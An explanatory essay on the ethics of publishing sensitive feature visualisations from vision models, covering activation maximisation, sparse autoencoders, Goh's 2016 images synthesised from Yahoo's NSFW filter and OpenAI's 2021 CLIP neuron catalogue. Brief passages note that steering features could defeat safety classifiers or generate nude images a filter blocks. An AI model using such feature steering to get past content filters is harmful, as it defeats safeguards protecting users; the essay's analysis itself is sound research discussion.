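# The ethics of publishing images of harmful or sensitive features in vision models

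## How a vision model's features are turned into pictures, and whom the pictures can harm

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image as input and returns information about it, such as a label or a matching caption. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work inside, usually rely on pictures as evidence of what the parts of a model respond to. Most of these pictures are harmless, such as a dog's ear or a brick wall. But models that learn from large collections of web images also develop parts that respond to pornography, injuries, hate symbols and the faces of particular people. A researcher who pictures what one of those parts responds to then has an image that many readers would rather not see, and has to decide whether to print, cover, describe or omit it. The right choice depends partly on how the researcher obtained the picture.

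### Neurons and features

The neuron is the smallest part of a vision model that researchers turn into pictures. It takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the products and passes the result on. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a neuron with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The sum, about 0.67, is the neuron's activation. A common rule sets negative sums to zero. In a convolutional network, one small set of weights slides across the whole image and produces a map of activations instead of a single number. Some researchers call this map a channel, and others call it a neuron.

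A feature is something a model detects, and it need not correspond to a single neuron. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, show one neuron that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. They treat a layer's activations as coordinates in a space, where each neuron is an axis and a combination of neurons is a direction. They found that random directions were often interpretable too, though less often than individual neurons. A feature is sensitive if its picture or label is sexual, violent, hateful, demeaning to a group or tied to an identifiable person. A neuron that responds to several unrelated subjects may be sensitive because of only one of them.

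### From noise to a picture

Activation maximisation means adjusting an image step by step until it excites a chosen feature as strongly as possible. Dumitru Erhan proposed it in 2009, and the result is called a feature visualisation. Write x for the image and f(x) for the feature's activation when the model receives x. The procedure starts from random noise. Backpropagation, the calculation that also serves to train networks, gives the gradient: for every pixel, which way its colour should move to raise the activation, and how strongly. All the pixels take a small step that way, the model processes the new image, and the cycle repeats until the activation is high enough or the steps run out. The model's weights stay frozen and only the picture changes. One step reads

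x ← x + η · ∇( f(x) + R(x) )

where ∇ stands for the gradient, η is the step size and R, the regulariser, is a score that rises as the image looks more natural. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, treat R as a penalty and write a minus sign in front of it, which comes to the same thing.

Without R, the method finds images that excite the feature, but people can't interpret them. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune show an image optimised for the "bell pepper" output of a network called CaffeNet. The network classified it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only a fine-grained pattern. To discourage such patterns, some regularisers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, and some blur the image a little at each step. Others shift, rotate and rescale the image at random, so that only patterns that survive small movements keep growing.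 Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps per image, with shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to five degrees. A newer method, *VITAL* (2025), matches the optimised picture to the statistics of real images.

A picture of a pornographic feature published without regularisation would be unrecognisable, so it would offend nobody but would also be poor evidence. Regularisation that makes a picture legible also makes it more likely to disturb, and much of the work on the technique since 2009 has gone into better regularisers.

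The largest early gain in realism came from generator networks. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) put a generator in front of CaffeNet that turned a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. They searched for the code whose image most activated a chosen neuron, instead of directly adjusting the 154,587 values in a CaffeNet input (227 by 227 pixels in three colours). The generator had been trained to rebuild photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and to produce images that another network could not tell from the originals.

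The images look natural for two reasons. The search can only reach pictures the generator can draw, and changing one number in the generator's input code changes many pixels together, so objects appear whole rather than in scattered fragments. The exception was faces, which the method drew badly.

More recent methods replace the earlier generator with diffusion models, the technique behind most current image generators. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises a text prompt until the images that Stable Diffusion makes from it activate the chosen neuron. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, use no prompt and draw images with probability proportional to p(x) · exp(β f(x)), where p(x) is the probability of x among natural images and β sets how much weight the feature gets. The logarithm of that product is β f(x) + log p(x) plus a constant, which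 has the same form as the earlier sum, except that R is now a learned estimate of how plausible an image is. They draw samples because the image that maximises such a sum can be very atypical. Four human raters judged how clearly the pictures conveyed a shared idea, on a scale from 1 to 4, and gave this method an average of 2.92, against 1.92 for a recent form of activation maximisation.

A strong learned prior makes the pictures more realistic, but as Olah and colleagues had already pointed out, it may be unclear what came from the vision model and what came from the prior. When the feature is sensitive, a diffusion model that has learned a lot about pornography or gore may add explicit detail that did not come from the feature.

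### Dataset examples and sparse autoencoders

The older and simpler method uses existing images. A researcher runs a large collection of images through the model, records how strongly the feature activates on each one, and keeps those with the highest activations, often the top nine. These dataset examples are usually photographs, so any people they show are usually real.

Dataset photographs and optimised pictures give different information about a neuron. A photograph of a bird on a branch does not show whether the neuron responds to the bird or the branch, whereas optimisation tends to separate the cause of an activation from things that merely accompany it. But photographs can correct the impression an optimised picture gives. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron whose optimised image suggested the top of a dog's head. Further optimised images, made to differ from each other, pointed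 to fur texture instead. The dataset examples supported this, and included a spoon that resembled dog fur in colour and texture.

Optimised pictures can also help explain dataset examples. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied activation maximisation to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found a feature whose dataset examples had no object or texture in common. It became clear that the examples shared a diagonal composition only after the optimised pictures showed diagonal strokes. Withholding either kind of picture therefore removes a check on the other.

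Szokalski and Modrzejewski's feature came from a sparse autoencoder, now a common tool for separating the subjects that a single neuron mixes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on the activity of one layer of the vision model. Its encoder turns the layer's activity v into a longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds v from z. In the simplest version, training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt v plus λ times the sum of the absolute values in z. The error term preserves the information in v, and the λ term keeps most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is a feature and corresponds to a direction in the original layer.

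In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) tested this on CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with their captions. They scored each neuron by how similar the images that strongly activated it were to one another. The best original neurons scored 0.01, while the best sparse autoencoder features scored at least 0.57, even when the autoencoder was no wider than the layer. In a survey with 1,000 questions, people chose which of two image sets was more focused, and their choices agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time.

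Some researchers doubt that the resulting features are what they seem. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared the usual measures of interpretability for vision autoencoders. The measures did not correlate with one another or with a new test in which a language model predicts a feature's activations from its description. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in language models are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, which is evidence that single neurons have been underrated. Because no accepted score shows whether a sensitive label such as "violence" or "nudity" is right, a reader who doubts the label needs to see images.

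Screening has also changed because there are now so many pictures to check. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, released more than 80 sparse coders for the vision models CLIP and DINO, most with 49,152 features each. At nine dataset examples per feature, one such coder would need up to 442,368 pictures, more than any author will look through before putting them online.

### Four possible harms

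The pictures can most obviously harm the people who view them. Readers can close a paper, but the people who produce its evidence have less choice. Each rater in the study by Zhou and colleagues looked at 1,200 generated images, four for each of 100 features under three methods. Those features were a random sample, and raters in a similar study of sensitive features would see just as many images, with much worse content. A synthetic image of an injury spares viewers the knowledge that it happened to someone, but it can be more extreme than any photograph. Szokalski and Modrzejewski's diagonal feature reached an activation of 10.6 under optimisation, compared with 3 to 4 in ordinary operation. Exaggerating a violent feature in the same way might well produce a picture worse than anything in the training set.

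Synthetic images and photographs differ most in the harm they can do to the person depicted. A dataset example can show an actual victim, or someone whose intimate picture was put online without consent, and publishing it exposes them again to a new audience. An optimised image usually doesn't depict a real person. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues retrieved the closest ImageNet images of the same class to check whether their method reproduced training photographs, and found no evidence of copying. That result covers only one generator from 2016, so newer generators need their own checks.

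A generated picture can resemble a real person without copying a photograph. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune report that neuroscientists optimised images to activate neurons in the brains of live macaques, and some of the images resembled monkeys and human nurses the animals often met. The generator had learned from ImageNet, so the resemblance presumably came from the animals' brains. By the same reasoning, a picture made for a feature that responds to a named person may look like that person. If the picture is sexual, saying that no camera was involved is a weak defence. Similarly, a demeaning caricature of an ethnic group insults its members whether a person, a camera or an optimiser made it.

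Misuse is harm that other people do with the published material. They may copy a photograph or try to find the person in it. With a synthetic image, publishing the code and the feature's number matters more than publishing the image, because anyone can use them to make more. *D-Scope* (2026) identifies one feature, out of 18,432 in an image generator, that tracks nudity. On 118 held-out images its AUROC was 0.980, which means that in about 98 of every 100 pairs of one nude and one other image, the feature was more active on the nude one. Such a feature could help people build a filter, but steering it upwards might generate the nude images the filter is meant to block. Szokalski and Modrzejewski acknowledge that someone who knows which features a safety classifier relies on could steer them to get past it, but they judge the added risk from their own work limited, since the model and its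 autoencoders were already public. Blurring the published figures would not prevent people from steering features in these ways.

The fourth harm falls on the researcher, who may break the law by making, holding or distributing an image. Photographs raise copyright and privacy questions, and a search through a web-scale dataset can turn up a file that is illegal to possess. An image generated by optimisation has no photographer and usually shows no real person, but the researcher has made it, and in some countries the law on sexual images of children covers pictures in which no real child appears. The legal risk can begin when the program runs, before any decision about publication.

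### The options, from open to closed

In an invented example, researchers find feature 2071 in a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP and call it "bleeding wound". They have one optimised picture, which shows red streaks on skin, and nine dataset examples: six photographs of injured people, two of actors in stage make-up and one of a cook with beetroot juice on both hands. A sceptic would suspect that the feature responds to red smears on skin rather than injury.

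| Option | What the authors publish | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | All ten pictures | The whole claim, including the cook |
| Warning | All ten, below a line naming the content | The same, for anyone who reads on |
| Click-to-reveal | All ten, each under a cover that a click removes | The same on a screen, nothing on paper |
| Redaction | All ten, with the red areas blurred | Settings and people, but not what the red is |
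| Verbal description | A sentence on each picture, or one for all | Whether the words fit the label |
| Declared omission | The feature's number and a note that its pictures are missing | That there is a gap, and where |
| Gated access | A note and an application form | Everything for approved applicants; for others, only that the material exists |
| Silent omission | Nothing | Nothing |

The order is rough, since gated access gives a few people far more than a verbal description gives anyone.

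Full images are useful because they let anyone check a claim immediately. OpenAI's *Microscope*, a website with pictures of every significant neuron in several vision models, gives each neuron its own link, so a reader who is told "this neuron detects cars" can look at its pictures. Adding a warning keeps nearly all of that value. For example, Gabriel Goh's 2016 post *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw* has one line above its explicit images saying they may be unsuitable for the workplace.

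Blurring the red areas in the images for feature 2071 would hide what is in dispute, whereas the blurred part of a news photograph is often incidental to the story. Readers could no longer tell the cook and the actors from the injured people. If the purpose is to protect the six injured people, covering their faces would protect them better and still let readers check the claim.

Readers can't tell from the text alone whether a verbal description is good. "Nine photographs of injuries" would have left out the cook. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) show that descriptions written from top-activating images tend to name whatever is prominent. They examined the 300 features on which two methods of description differed most. For one model, descriptions based on top images with the active regions highlighted named an animal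 instead of the background in 125 cases.

Their alternative uses no photographs. They feed the model a blank white image, add the feature's direction to its internal activity and ask the attached language model to describe the image. The descriptions avoid the animal error but are less accurate overall. To test a description, Ferrando and colleagues generate images from it and compare the feature's activation on those with its activation on random photographs. For Google's Gemma 3, the AUROC was 0.675 for the blank-image method, up to 0.791 for descriptions from top images and up to 0.838 for the two combined. A reader could test the description "bleeding wound" the same way, but would have to generate pictures of bleeding wounds.

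Disclosing that pictures were left out is most useful when the model and the autoencoder are public, because readers can then use the number given, 2071, to compute the missing pictures privately. If the weights are closed, readers learn only that something was omitted, and gated access may be the only way for outsiders to check the claim. Someone must then manage that access, decide who qualifies and keep answering applications years after publication.

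Undisclosed omissions can make the remaining results misleading. Suppose researchers sort 200 features by subject and drop the eight violent ones without telling readers. Their table will show no violent features among 192, when the true share was 4 per cent, and a reader who wants to know what CLIP learned from the web will get a wrong answer and have no reason to question it. Public weights only partly protect against this. Someone using a method such as *ESSI* (2026), which searches a vision model's autoencoder features by meaning, might find the missing eight, but only if they already thought to look.

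## Pornographic images synthesised from Yahoo's filter in 2016

On 30 September 2016, Yahoo released a neural network that scores how likely an image is to be pornographic (The Register, 2016). Websites use such programs, known as NSFW classifiers, to filter what their users upload. Gabriel Goh, then a doctoral researcher, soon used activation maximisation to synthesise images from the network and published them. Many were explicit. Readers already knew what the network detected, because Yahoo had trained it for that purpose. The case therefore makes it unusually easy to see what explicit pictures add to a description in words.

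### What Yahoo released

Mahadeokar and Pesavento, the Yahoo engineers who announced the release, wrote that they knew of no other open-source model for identifying pornographic images. They had started from a network that sorted ImageNet pictures into 1,000 classes, replaced its last layer with a two-output layer, and continued training on images labelled safe or unsafe for work. The network combines the two outputs into a score between 0 and 1. In the documentation for Yahoo's *open_nsfw* (2016), the engineers advise developers to treat scores below 0.2 as probably safe and those above 0.8 as probably pornographic. They intend the network only for pornographic images, not for sketches, cartoons or graphic violence.

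Yahoo published the trained network, a file of about 23 megabytes, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. It withheld the training images and "other details", citing only "the nature of the data". This could refer to the privacy of the people photographed, to copyright or to obscenity law. Whether withholding the material worked depends on which of these Yahoo had in mind.

### How Goh made the pictures

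Active Archives' *NSFW "dreams"* (2016) dates Goh's experiments to October 2016, a month after the filter's release. Goh searched through the input codes of the generator from Nguyen and colleagues. Random codes produced images that looked mostly like abstract art and received low scores from the filter. Goh then adjusted the code to maximise the score. In *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw*, he calls the results "clearly pornographic", although the warning at the top of the post mentions only "abstract depictions of nudity".

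Next he reversed the search to lower the score, and it produced hills, streams and pleasant scenery. Random pictures already scored low, so the search should have changed little if "safe" only meant that nothing pornographic was present.

Goh found the explanation one layer back, in the network's two outputs. One neuron responds to pornography and the other to safe images. Write a for the activation of the first and b for the activation of the second. The score D is

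D = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + eᵇ⁻ᵃ)

so only the difference between a and b matters. Activations of 6 and 2 give a score of 0.98, and so do activations of 4 and 0. A search that lowers D can therefore succeed by raising b, and the landscapes are what raises b. The formula also means that a picture which strongly excites both neurons can score 0.5, exactly like a picture that excites neither. Goh tried exciting both at once. To his surprise one neuron still dominated, but the other contributed enough to give the pictures a very different character, which Gizmodo Australia compared to Salvador Dalí.

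In the last step, Goh combined Yahoo's filter with a second network, which sorts photographs into 205 kinds of place. He searched for images that raised a weighted sum of the two networks' outputs, such as "beach" and "pornographic". The formula in the post omits an adjustment, and Goh refers readers to his code for it. For each of eight scenes, he published five pictures labelled safe and five labelled unsafe, each with the filter's score beside it.

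| Scene | Scores of pictures labelled safe | Scores of pictures labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Beach | 0.007, 0.04, 0.008, 0.01, 0.008 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Canyon | 0.008, 0.0001, 0.02, 0.008, 0.02 | 1, 0.6, 1, 1, 1 |
| Concert | 0.002, 0.002, 0.002, 0.006, 0.0003 | 0.9, 1, 1, 0.9, 1 |
| Coral reef | 0.01, 0.003, 0.008, 0.01, 0.006 | 0.9, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Desert | 0.06, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.7 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
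| Museum | 0.01, 0.01, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Tower | 0.1, 0.4, 0.0008, 0.004, 0.0007 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Volcano | 0.04, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02, 0.004 | 0.9, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 |

Of the 40 unsafe pictures, 38 scored at least 0.9, and 36 of the 40 safe ones scored 0.1 or less. Three of the four exceptions among the safe pictures are deserts, and one of those scored 0.9, well into the range that Yahoo's engineers treat as pornographic. Smooth, sand-coloured curves may resemble skin. A reader has to see the picture, not just its score, to tell whether it contains something explicit or the filter made a mistake. The table does not show how often the method works, because Goh picked his favourite results.

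### Which findings needed the explicit pictures

The most informative results were the pastoral landscapes, which are inoffensive and could have been published without the pornographic images. Goh thought the scenery was probably an artefact of the safe images in Yahoo's training set. If many of those were landscapes, the network could have learned to treat scenery as a sign of safety. This is plausible, since little pornography is set in open countryside, but other explanations also fit. The art project Possible Bodies (2017), which turned Goh's results into a booklet, contrasts the zoomed-in pornographic image with the zoomed-out landscape. On that reading, the safe neuron may respond partly to distance.

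The generator may also have influenced the result. It drew faces badly, so if the safe neuron responds to clothed people as well as to hills, the search may still have produced only hills. Anyone could check this without looking at anything explicit, by running photographs of landscapes, offices and portraits through Yahoo's network and comparing b.

The explicit pictures are relevant to a different claim, that the filter had learned what sexual anatomy looks like. This was an open question in 2016. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) recount in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* that early filters measured how much of an image was skin, and could mistake people in bikinis for pornography. Goh's pictures are good evidence that Yahoo's network had learned to detect more than skin. The generator was trained on ImageNet's pictures of everyday objects and animals,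 so the sexual content presumably came from the filter.

A written description could have conveyed most of this finding. Gizmodo Australia opened its report with the landscapes, then said bluntly that maximising the score produced a great many penises. That is more informative than Goh's own "clearly pornographic" because it names what the filter responds to. Readers would have to trust the writer, but the network and Goh's code were public, so a sceptic could generate the images privately. Goh could also have asked a few people who did not know the source of the images to describe what they saw, and reported their answers.

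The combined scenes are harder to describe in words. Goh reports that some looked innocent at first, but that once he had noticed the sexual content he could not stop seeing it. He distinguishes them from adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a network misclassifies them while people notice nothing odd. Readers can test this claim about how viewers respond only by looking at the images. One or two of the subtle pictures would have been enough for that, though, and the most garish ones add nothing to the argument. Possible Bodies divided the material more cleanly than Goh did, putting the explicit results in a separate booklet, *nsfw*, so that people could take the landscapes without them.

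The software firm Clarifai's study of its own filter divides in much the same way. In *What convolutional neural networks look at when they see nudity*, Ryan describes how the firm traced its network's activations back to the pixels of photographs. In fairly mild photographs, red lips and navels raised the score, probably because too few of the safe training images contained them. An ordinary accuracy test on 428,271 images had missed the problem, and Ryan points out that the test images probably had the same gap. The hardcore photographs served only as a sanity check, and a list of the body parts detected would have reported the result just as well. But the mild photographs could also do harm, because they showed recognisable women and the post presents versions altered to look more pornographic. A synthetic picture of nobody in particular would have been better for those women, even if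 it were more explicit.

### Tom White's prints and the limits of a score

Printing only the scores to spare readers the images can mislead, as the work of Tom White, an artist in New Zealand, shows. Instead of a generator, White uses a drawing program that can only lay down strokes of ink, and searches at random for positions, thicknesses and colours that raise a classifier's response. In *Shared Visual Abstractions* (2019), he tested the method on ordinary objects. A network that had played no part in making his print of a tick (the parasite) responded more strongly to it than to any of the 50 photographs of ticks in a standard test set.

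In 2018 White used the method against pornography filters. The resulting screen prints show flat abstract shapes, and White told Meier, in *Synthetic Abstractions*, that he does not know whether they depict a man, a woman or any nudity. Bailey (2018) reports in *AI Artists Expose “Kinks” In Algorithmic Censorship* that the blogging site Tumblr flagged *Mustard Dream* as adult content, and that Amazon's filter scored it 92.4 per cent for "explicit nudity". White also analysed 20,000 prints from the Museum of Modern Art in New York, and Google's and Amazon's filters would have blocked *Mustard Dream* before any of them. Yahoo's network, which Goh had used, labelled another print, *Pitch Dream*, NSFW, according to the print's gallery page. Yahoo's engineers had excluded drawings from the network's scope, so they had allowed for this failure.

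People also disagree about the prints. Bailey finds them innocuous. Hertzmann (2019), in *Aesthetics of Neural Network Art*, calls them "pure abstraction" but also "oddly pornographic", which suggests that the filters and at least one human viewer responded to some of the same cues. White's 2019 survey shows how to investigate this. He showed twelve students four pairs of prints of ordinary objects and asked them to pick the right word for each pair from a list of four. All twelve got every pair right. A student guessing separately on each pair would have a 1 in 256 chance of doing so. The survey left out the explicit prints, so nobody knows how many strangers would pick "pornography" for *Pitch Dream*.

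The filter can therefore give a score near 1 both to a picture that nearly everyone would call pornographic and to one that might hang in an office. Nguyen and colleagues had already found no correlation between how strongly a picture activates a neuron and how recognisable the picture is. If Goh had published only the scores, readers could not have told which kind of picture he had made. An abstract print in White's style would be easier to publish, but it would not show whether the filter had learned anatomy.

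For the same reason, an NSFW classifier is a poor tool for deciding which figures to cover. Riccio and colleagues tested a later port of Yahoo's network and two other filters. The Yahoo port flagged 94.7 per cent of 3,043 pornographic images, but also 35.8 per cent of 3,173 nudes from the online art collection WikiArt and 47.9 per cent of 143 contemporary artworks that online platforms had censored. Riccio and colleagues counted every artwork as safe, and some viewers would disagree. But the three filters also gave the same result for only 60 of the 143 censored artworks. Later filters have improved, and White says his prints now work less well. However, Le Random's *Crimson Dream* reports that Google's filter rated one of them likely "Adult" and very likely "Racy" five years after he made it.

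### What withholding the photographs achieved

Yahoo's decision to withhold its training images did not hide their subject. Nguyen and colleagues had listed an unknown training set as one reason to synthesise images, and Goh's experiment is a good example. The published weights held enough information about pornography for a generator that had not been trained on Yahoo's images to produce pornographic ones.

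As far as anyone can tell, Goh's pictures did not expose the people in Yahoo's training photographs. His search optimised a single score rather than trying to rebuild a particular image. Yahoo withheld the photographs, which protected the people in them from direct exposure but also kept outsiders from checking Goh's pictures for copying, as Nguyen and colleagues had checked theirs.

This protection matters because such collections can contain images gathered without consent and images of child abuse. *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research*, by Cintaqia, Arya and colleagues, points out that researchers typically scrape nude images from the internet or reuse existing sets, and that collecting and distributing such images without consent is a common form of sexual abuse. NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 scraped images that circulated among researchers, contained images of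 abused children, according to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* reports that more than 120 of the images showed identified or known victims, and that over 250 academic works had cited or used the set. Yahoo's collection may have held no such images, but releasing it would have risked distributing them. Yahoo did not say how it had obtained its images, and keeping them private did not make up for any lack of consent when it gathered them.

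The decision did not keep collections of pornography scarce, if that was its aim. In early 2019, Synced (2019) reported on a public set of 220,000 NSFW images built for training filters. Yahoo's model may even have helped with later collections. Riccio and colleagues say the NudeNet classifier was first trained on 160,000 automatically labelled images, and they mention Yahoo's model in connection with the labelling.

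Yahoo could have withheld the network too, but that would have given only partial protection. Ryan's post includes a test that covers parts of a photograph and records how the score changes, which requires only online access to a filter. White's prints set off Google's and Amazon's filters, although both companies keep their networks private. Open weights did make explicit images easier to produce. The artist Jake Elwes used Yahoo's network to make a twelve-minute film of synthetic pornography, and Mario Klingemann evolved a series of images for the highest possible NSFW rating. Bailey notes that both cite Goh as an early example, but blurring Goh's figures would hardly have stopped them.

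Withholding the "other details" was a greater loss than withholding the photographs. Yahoo's stated reason fits the pornographic half of the collection much better than the safe half. A count of what the safe images showed, such as landscapes, offices and portraits, would have let readers check Goh's explanation for the hills and streams without Yahoo publishing any photographs.

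## OpenAI's public catalogue of CLIP neurons in 2021

OpenAI announced CLIP in January 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Unlike with Yahoo's filter, nobody had decided what it should detect. Two months later, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described CLIP neurons for pornography, hate speech, Adolf Hitler and mental illness, and one that linked terrorism with Islam. OpenAI also put pictures for every neuron of one CLIP model on its Microscope website. Gabriel Goh, who had synthesised the pictures from Yahoo's filter in 2016, led the research.

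### Pictures, descriptions and links

Goh and colleagues call these neurons multimodal because they respond to a subject in photographs, drawings and writing. A Spider-Man neuron responds to people in the costume, to comics and to the written word "spider". To label a neuron, the team looked at its feature visualisations, its dataset examples and the English words that activated it most when drawn as images. They could interpret 76 per cent of a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer. Another 18 per cent responded to several unrelated subjects, and the team could not interpret the remaining 6 per cent.

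The sensitive neurons got very uneven treatment, both in the article and in OpenAI's blog post about it.

| What the neuron responds to | Evidence in the article's discussion | Mention in the blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography | A picture, and the caption text that best matches the neuron | None |
| Hate speech and sexual content | One clause | None |
| Hitler | A description of the optimised picture | None |
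| Mental illness | A description, and a chart of labelled images | None |
| Terrorism, Islam and the Middle East | Words that excite the neuron, and a similarity score | One clause, with the number 1895 |
| Immigration and Latin America | Brief mentions | One clause, with the number 395 |
| Dark-skinned people and gorillas | None | One sentence, with the number 1257 |

Readers do not need to see the optimised picture for the Hitler neuron, because most can imagine it from a description. Goh and colleagues write that the picture contains swastikas and a figure who seems to be giving a Nazi salute. They add that the neuron also responds to loosely related subjects such as German food, which the picture alone would not have revealed.

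Neuron 1257 is the most demeaning case, and OpenAI handled it with the most restraint. The blog post describes it in one sentence and compares it with earlier photo-tagging incidents that OpenAI considers unacceptable. Neither the post nor the article refers to a figure of it. Readers who wanted to see its pictures had to look up its number in Microscope.

A label can demean a group even without a picture. In one place, the article describes what appears to be a single neuron as a "terrorism" neuron that responds to the Middle East. Elsewhere it calls it a "terrorism/Islam" neuron, and the blog post calls it a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism. The blog post's description suggests that CLIP represents a whole region mainly through violence, while the article's first description suggests that it represents violence partly through a region. Which is more accurate depends on what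 excites the neuron most, but readers who never check will accept the name they are given.

The article also has a large overview diagram with pictures of selected neurons from families such as persons, religions and regions. Each picture links to the neuron's page in Microscope. For each neuron, the authors chose either an ordinary feature visualisation or a "faceted" one, whichever illustrated it better.

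Faceted feature visualisation steers the picture towards a theme, such as faces, lettering or architecture. The researchers collect images of the theme and train a simple classifier to tell them from ordinary images, using the activity of an early layer. They then look for the image x that maximises

f(g(x)) + wᵀ( g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) )

where g(x) is the early layer's activity, f calculates the neuron's activation from that activity, w holds the classifier's weights and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first term is ordinary activation maximisation. The second rewards signs of the theme, but the gradient ∇f gives little weight to signs that hardly affect the neuron.

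This method lets researchers choose how to show a sensitive neuron. A neuron for a region might appear as a street sign, a building, a landscape or a face. The face is the most likely to insult people, because it looks like a portrait of a typical member of the group. It is also easy to misread, since it appears partly because the researchers asked for a face. Lettering would often support the same label with less risk of caricature. Readers need to know which theme the researchers chose, or they may think the neuron responds mainly to faces when it responds more strongly to flags.

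### Three warnings and a policy of frankness

Goh and colleagues placed warnings at the start of three sections, on persons, emotions and regions. In each, they write that the discussion is meant to be "descriptive and frank" about what the model learned from the internet and is not an endorsement, and they end with "This content may be disturbing to some readers." The first warning also mentions political figures and people who committed crimes against humanity, and the second mentions the mental illness neuron. In the third, they caution that CLIP's picture of the world may reflect "prejudices and stereotypes, sensitive regional situations, and colonialism".

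Some of the most sensitive material is outside the sections with warnings. The introduction, which mentions CLIP's association of terrorism with Islam, and the overview diagram both come before all three warnings. The detailed evidence on terrorism and Islam is in a later section on general properties of the neurons, and the picture of the pornography neuron is in the section on language. Neither section has a warning. The language section also reports that CLIP's representation of feeling "confident" draws on a neuron for overweight people, and "pressured" on one for Asian culture.

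The authors say they do not endorse what they found, which protects them from an accusation few readers would make but does little for a Muslim reader who learns that a widely used model associates their religion with terrorism. Their specific comments are more helpful because they correct particular misreadings where readers might make them. The authors write that the links from immigration to Latin America and from terrorism to the Middle East seem "Americentric or even racist". In discussing a neuron that responds to the Pride flag, they say they see no evidence that CLIP can tell anyone's sexual orientation from their face.

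### Evidence that needs no disturbing picture

The article's strongest evidence is a set of charts that show how a neuron responds across its whole range, not only at the top. For the Donald Trump neuron, the team divided the activation range into equal steps, searched millions of images to fill the extreme steps, and sampled a fixed number from each step. Nick Cammarata then sorted about 650 images into categories without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The resulting chart shows the estimated probability that an image belongs to each category at each level of activation. More than 90 per cent of the images that activated the neuron above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump.

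Blind labelling makes it harder for a researcher to see what they expect in the images that activate a neuron most strongly. It also unexpectedly revealed that images related to black and gay rights pushed the Trump neuron's activation well below zero. The sample contained only four such images, so the team took the top ten Google Images results for "black rights" and for "gay rights", without looking at their activations first, and found the same effect.

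One neuron responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". Its strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols, so nine top dataset examples of flags would have made it look harmless. The chart also showed its medium activations, which are much more common. These came mostly from images of people and appeared to track ethnicity.

The charts show precision but not recall, as Goh and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a million images include 1,000 of Trump, and 100 of those, along with eight other images, activate the neuron above 30 standard deviations. Trump then appears in 93 per cent of the images above 30. The other 900 images of Trump fall below that level, where they make up less than 0.1 per cent of almost a million images, too small a share to notice on the chart. The team partly addressed this by collecting photographs of named politicians and others giving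 speeches, and measuring the neuron's response to each person.

Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Cammarata labelled the images without knowing their activations, but the categories came from the team's hypothesis about the neuron. The article gives no figures on whether a second person would have sorted the images the same way. The images came from a private validation set, so outsiders cannot repeat the exercise on the same images, even with the model's weights. A chart lets readers avoid the images, but someone has to look at them to make it, and Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 in all. The article has charts for the Trump, mental illness and Ghana neurons, but none for pornography, hate speech or terrorism, where readers most need an alternative to pictures.

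For terrorism and Islam, the authors used written words. They drew single words as images, black on white, and recorded the activations. The neuron responded to "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". They then compared words across the whole layer with the cosine similarity

s = (a − m) · (b − m) / ( |a − m| |b − m| )

where a and b are the lists of activations for two words and m is the average over 10,000 English words. A score of 1 means that the two lists point the same way, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. "Terrorist" and "Muslims" scored 0.52, the highest value the authors saw for any word that did not contain "terror". Subtracting m is essential. Without it, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" score about 0.98, mostly because both are black text on a white background. A careless author could have published that figure as proof of extreme prejudice.

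The similarity score of 0.52 does not quite show that the association is more than an illusion from looking at one neuron, though Goh and colleagues take it as a sign of this. A single neuron could produce the same score if it accounted for 0.72 of the length of both lists and the rest of the two lists had nothing in common, because 0.72² is about 0.52. Recalculating the score without the terrorism neuron would settle whether that neuron explains the result, and nobody would have to look at a disturbing image.

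The score also does not show what kind of link CLIP has learned. Captions that blame Muslims for terrorism would raise the score, but so might captions about Muslims who condemn terrorism or are killed by it. The paper does not give the scores for other religions. Because the score compares written words, it does not show how CLIP would label a photograph of a mosque.

*MultiModal Bias* (2023) describes a test of another OpenAI CLIP model, using images to represent religions, nationalities and other groups. "Terrorist" was the second-closest word to Islam, and "extremist" was the fifth. The association is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one network or to written words, though it may still come from training data that the two models share.

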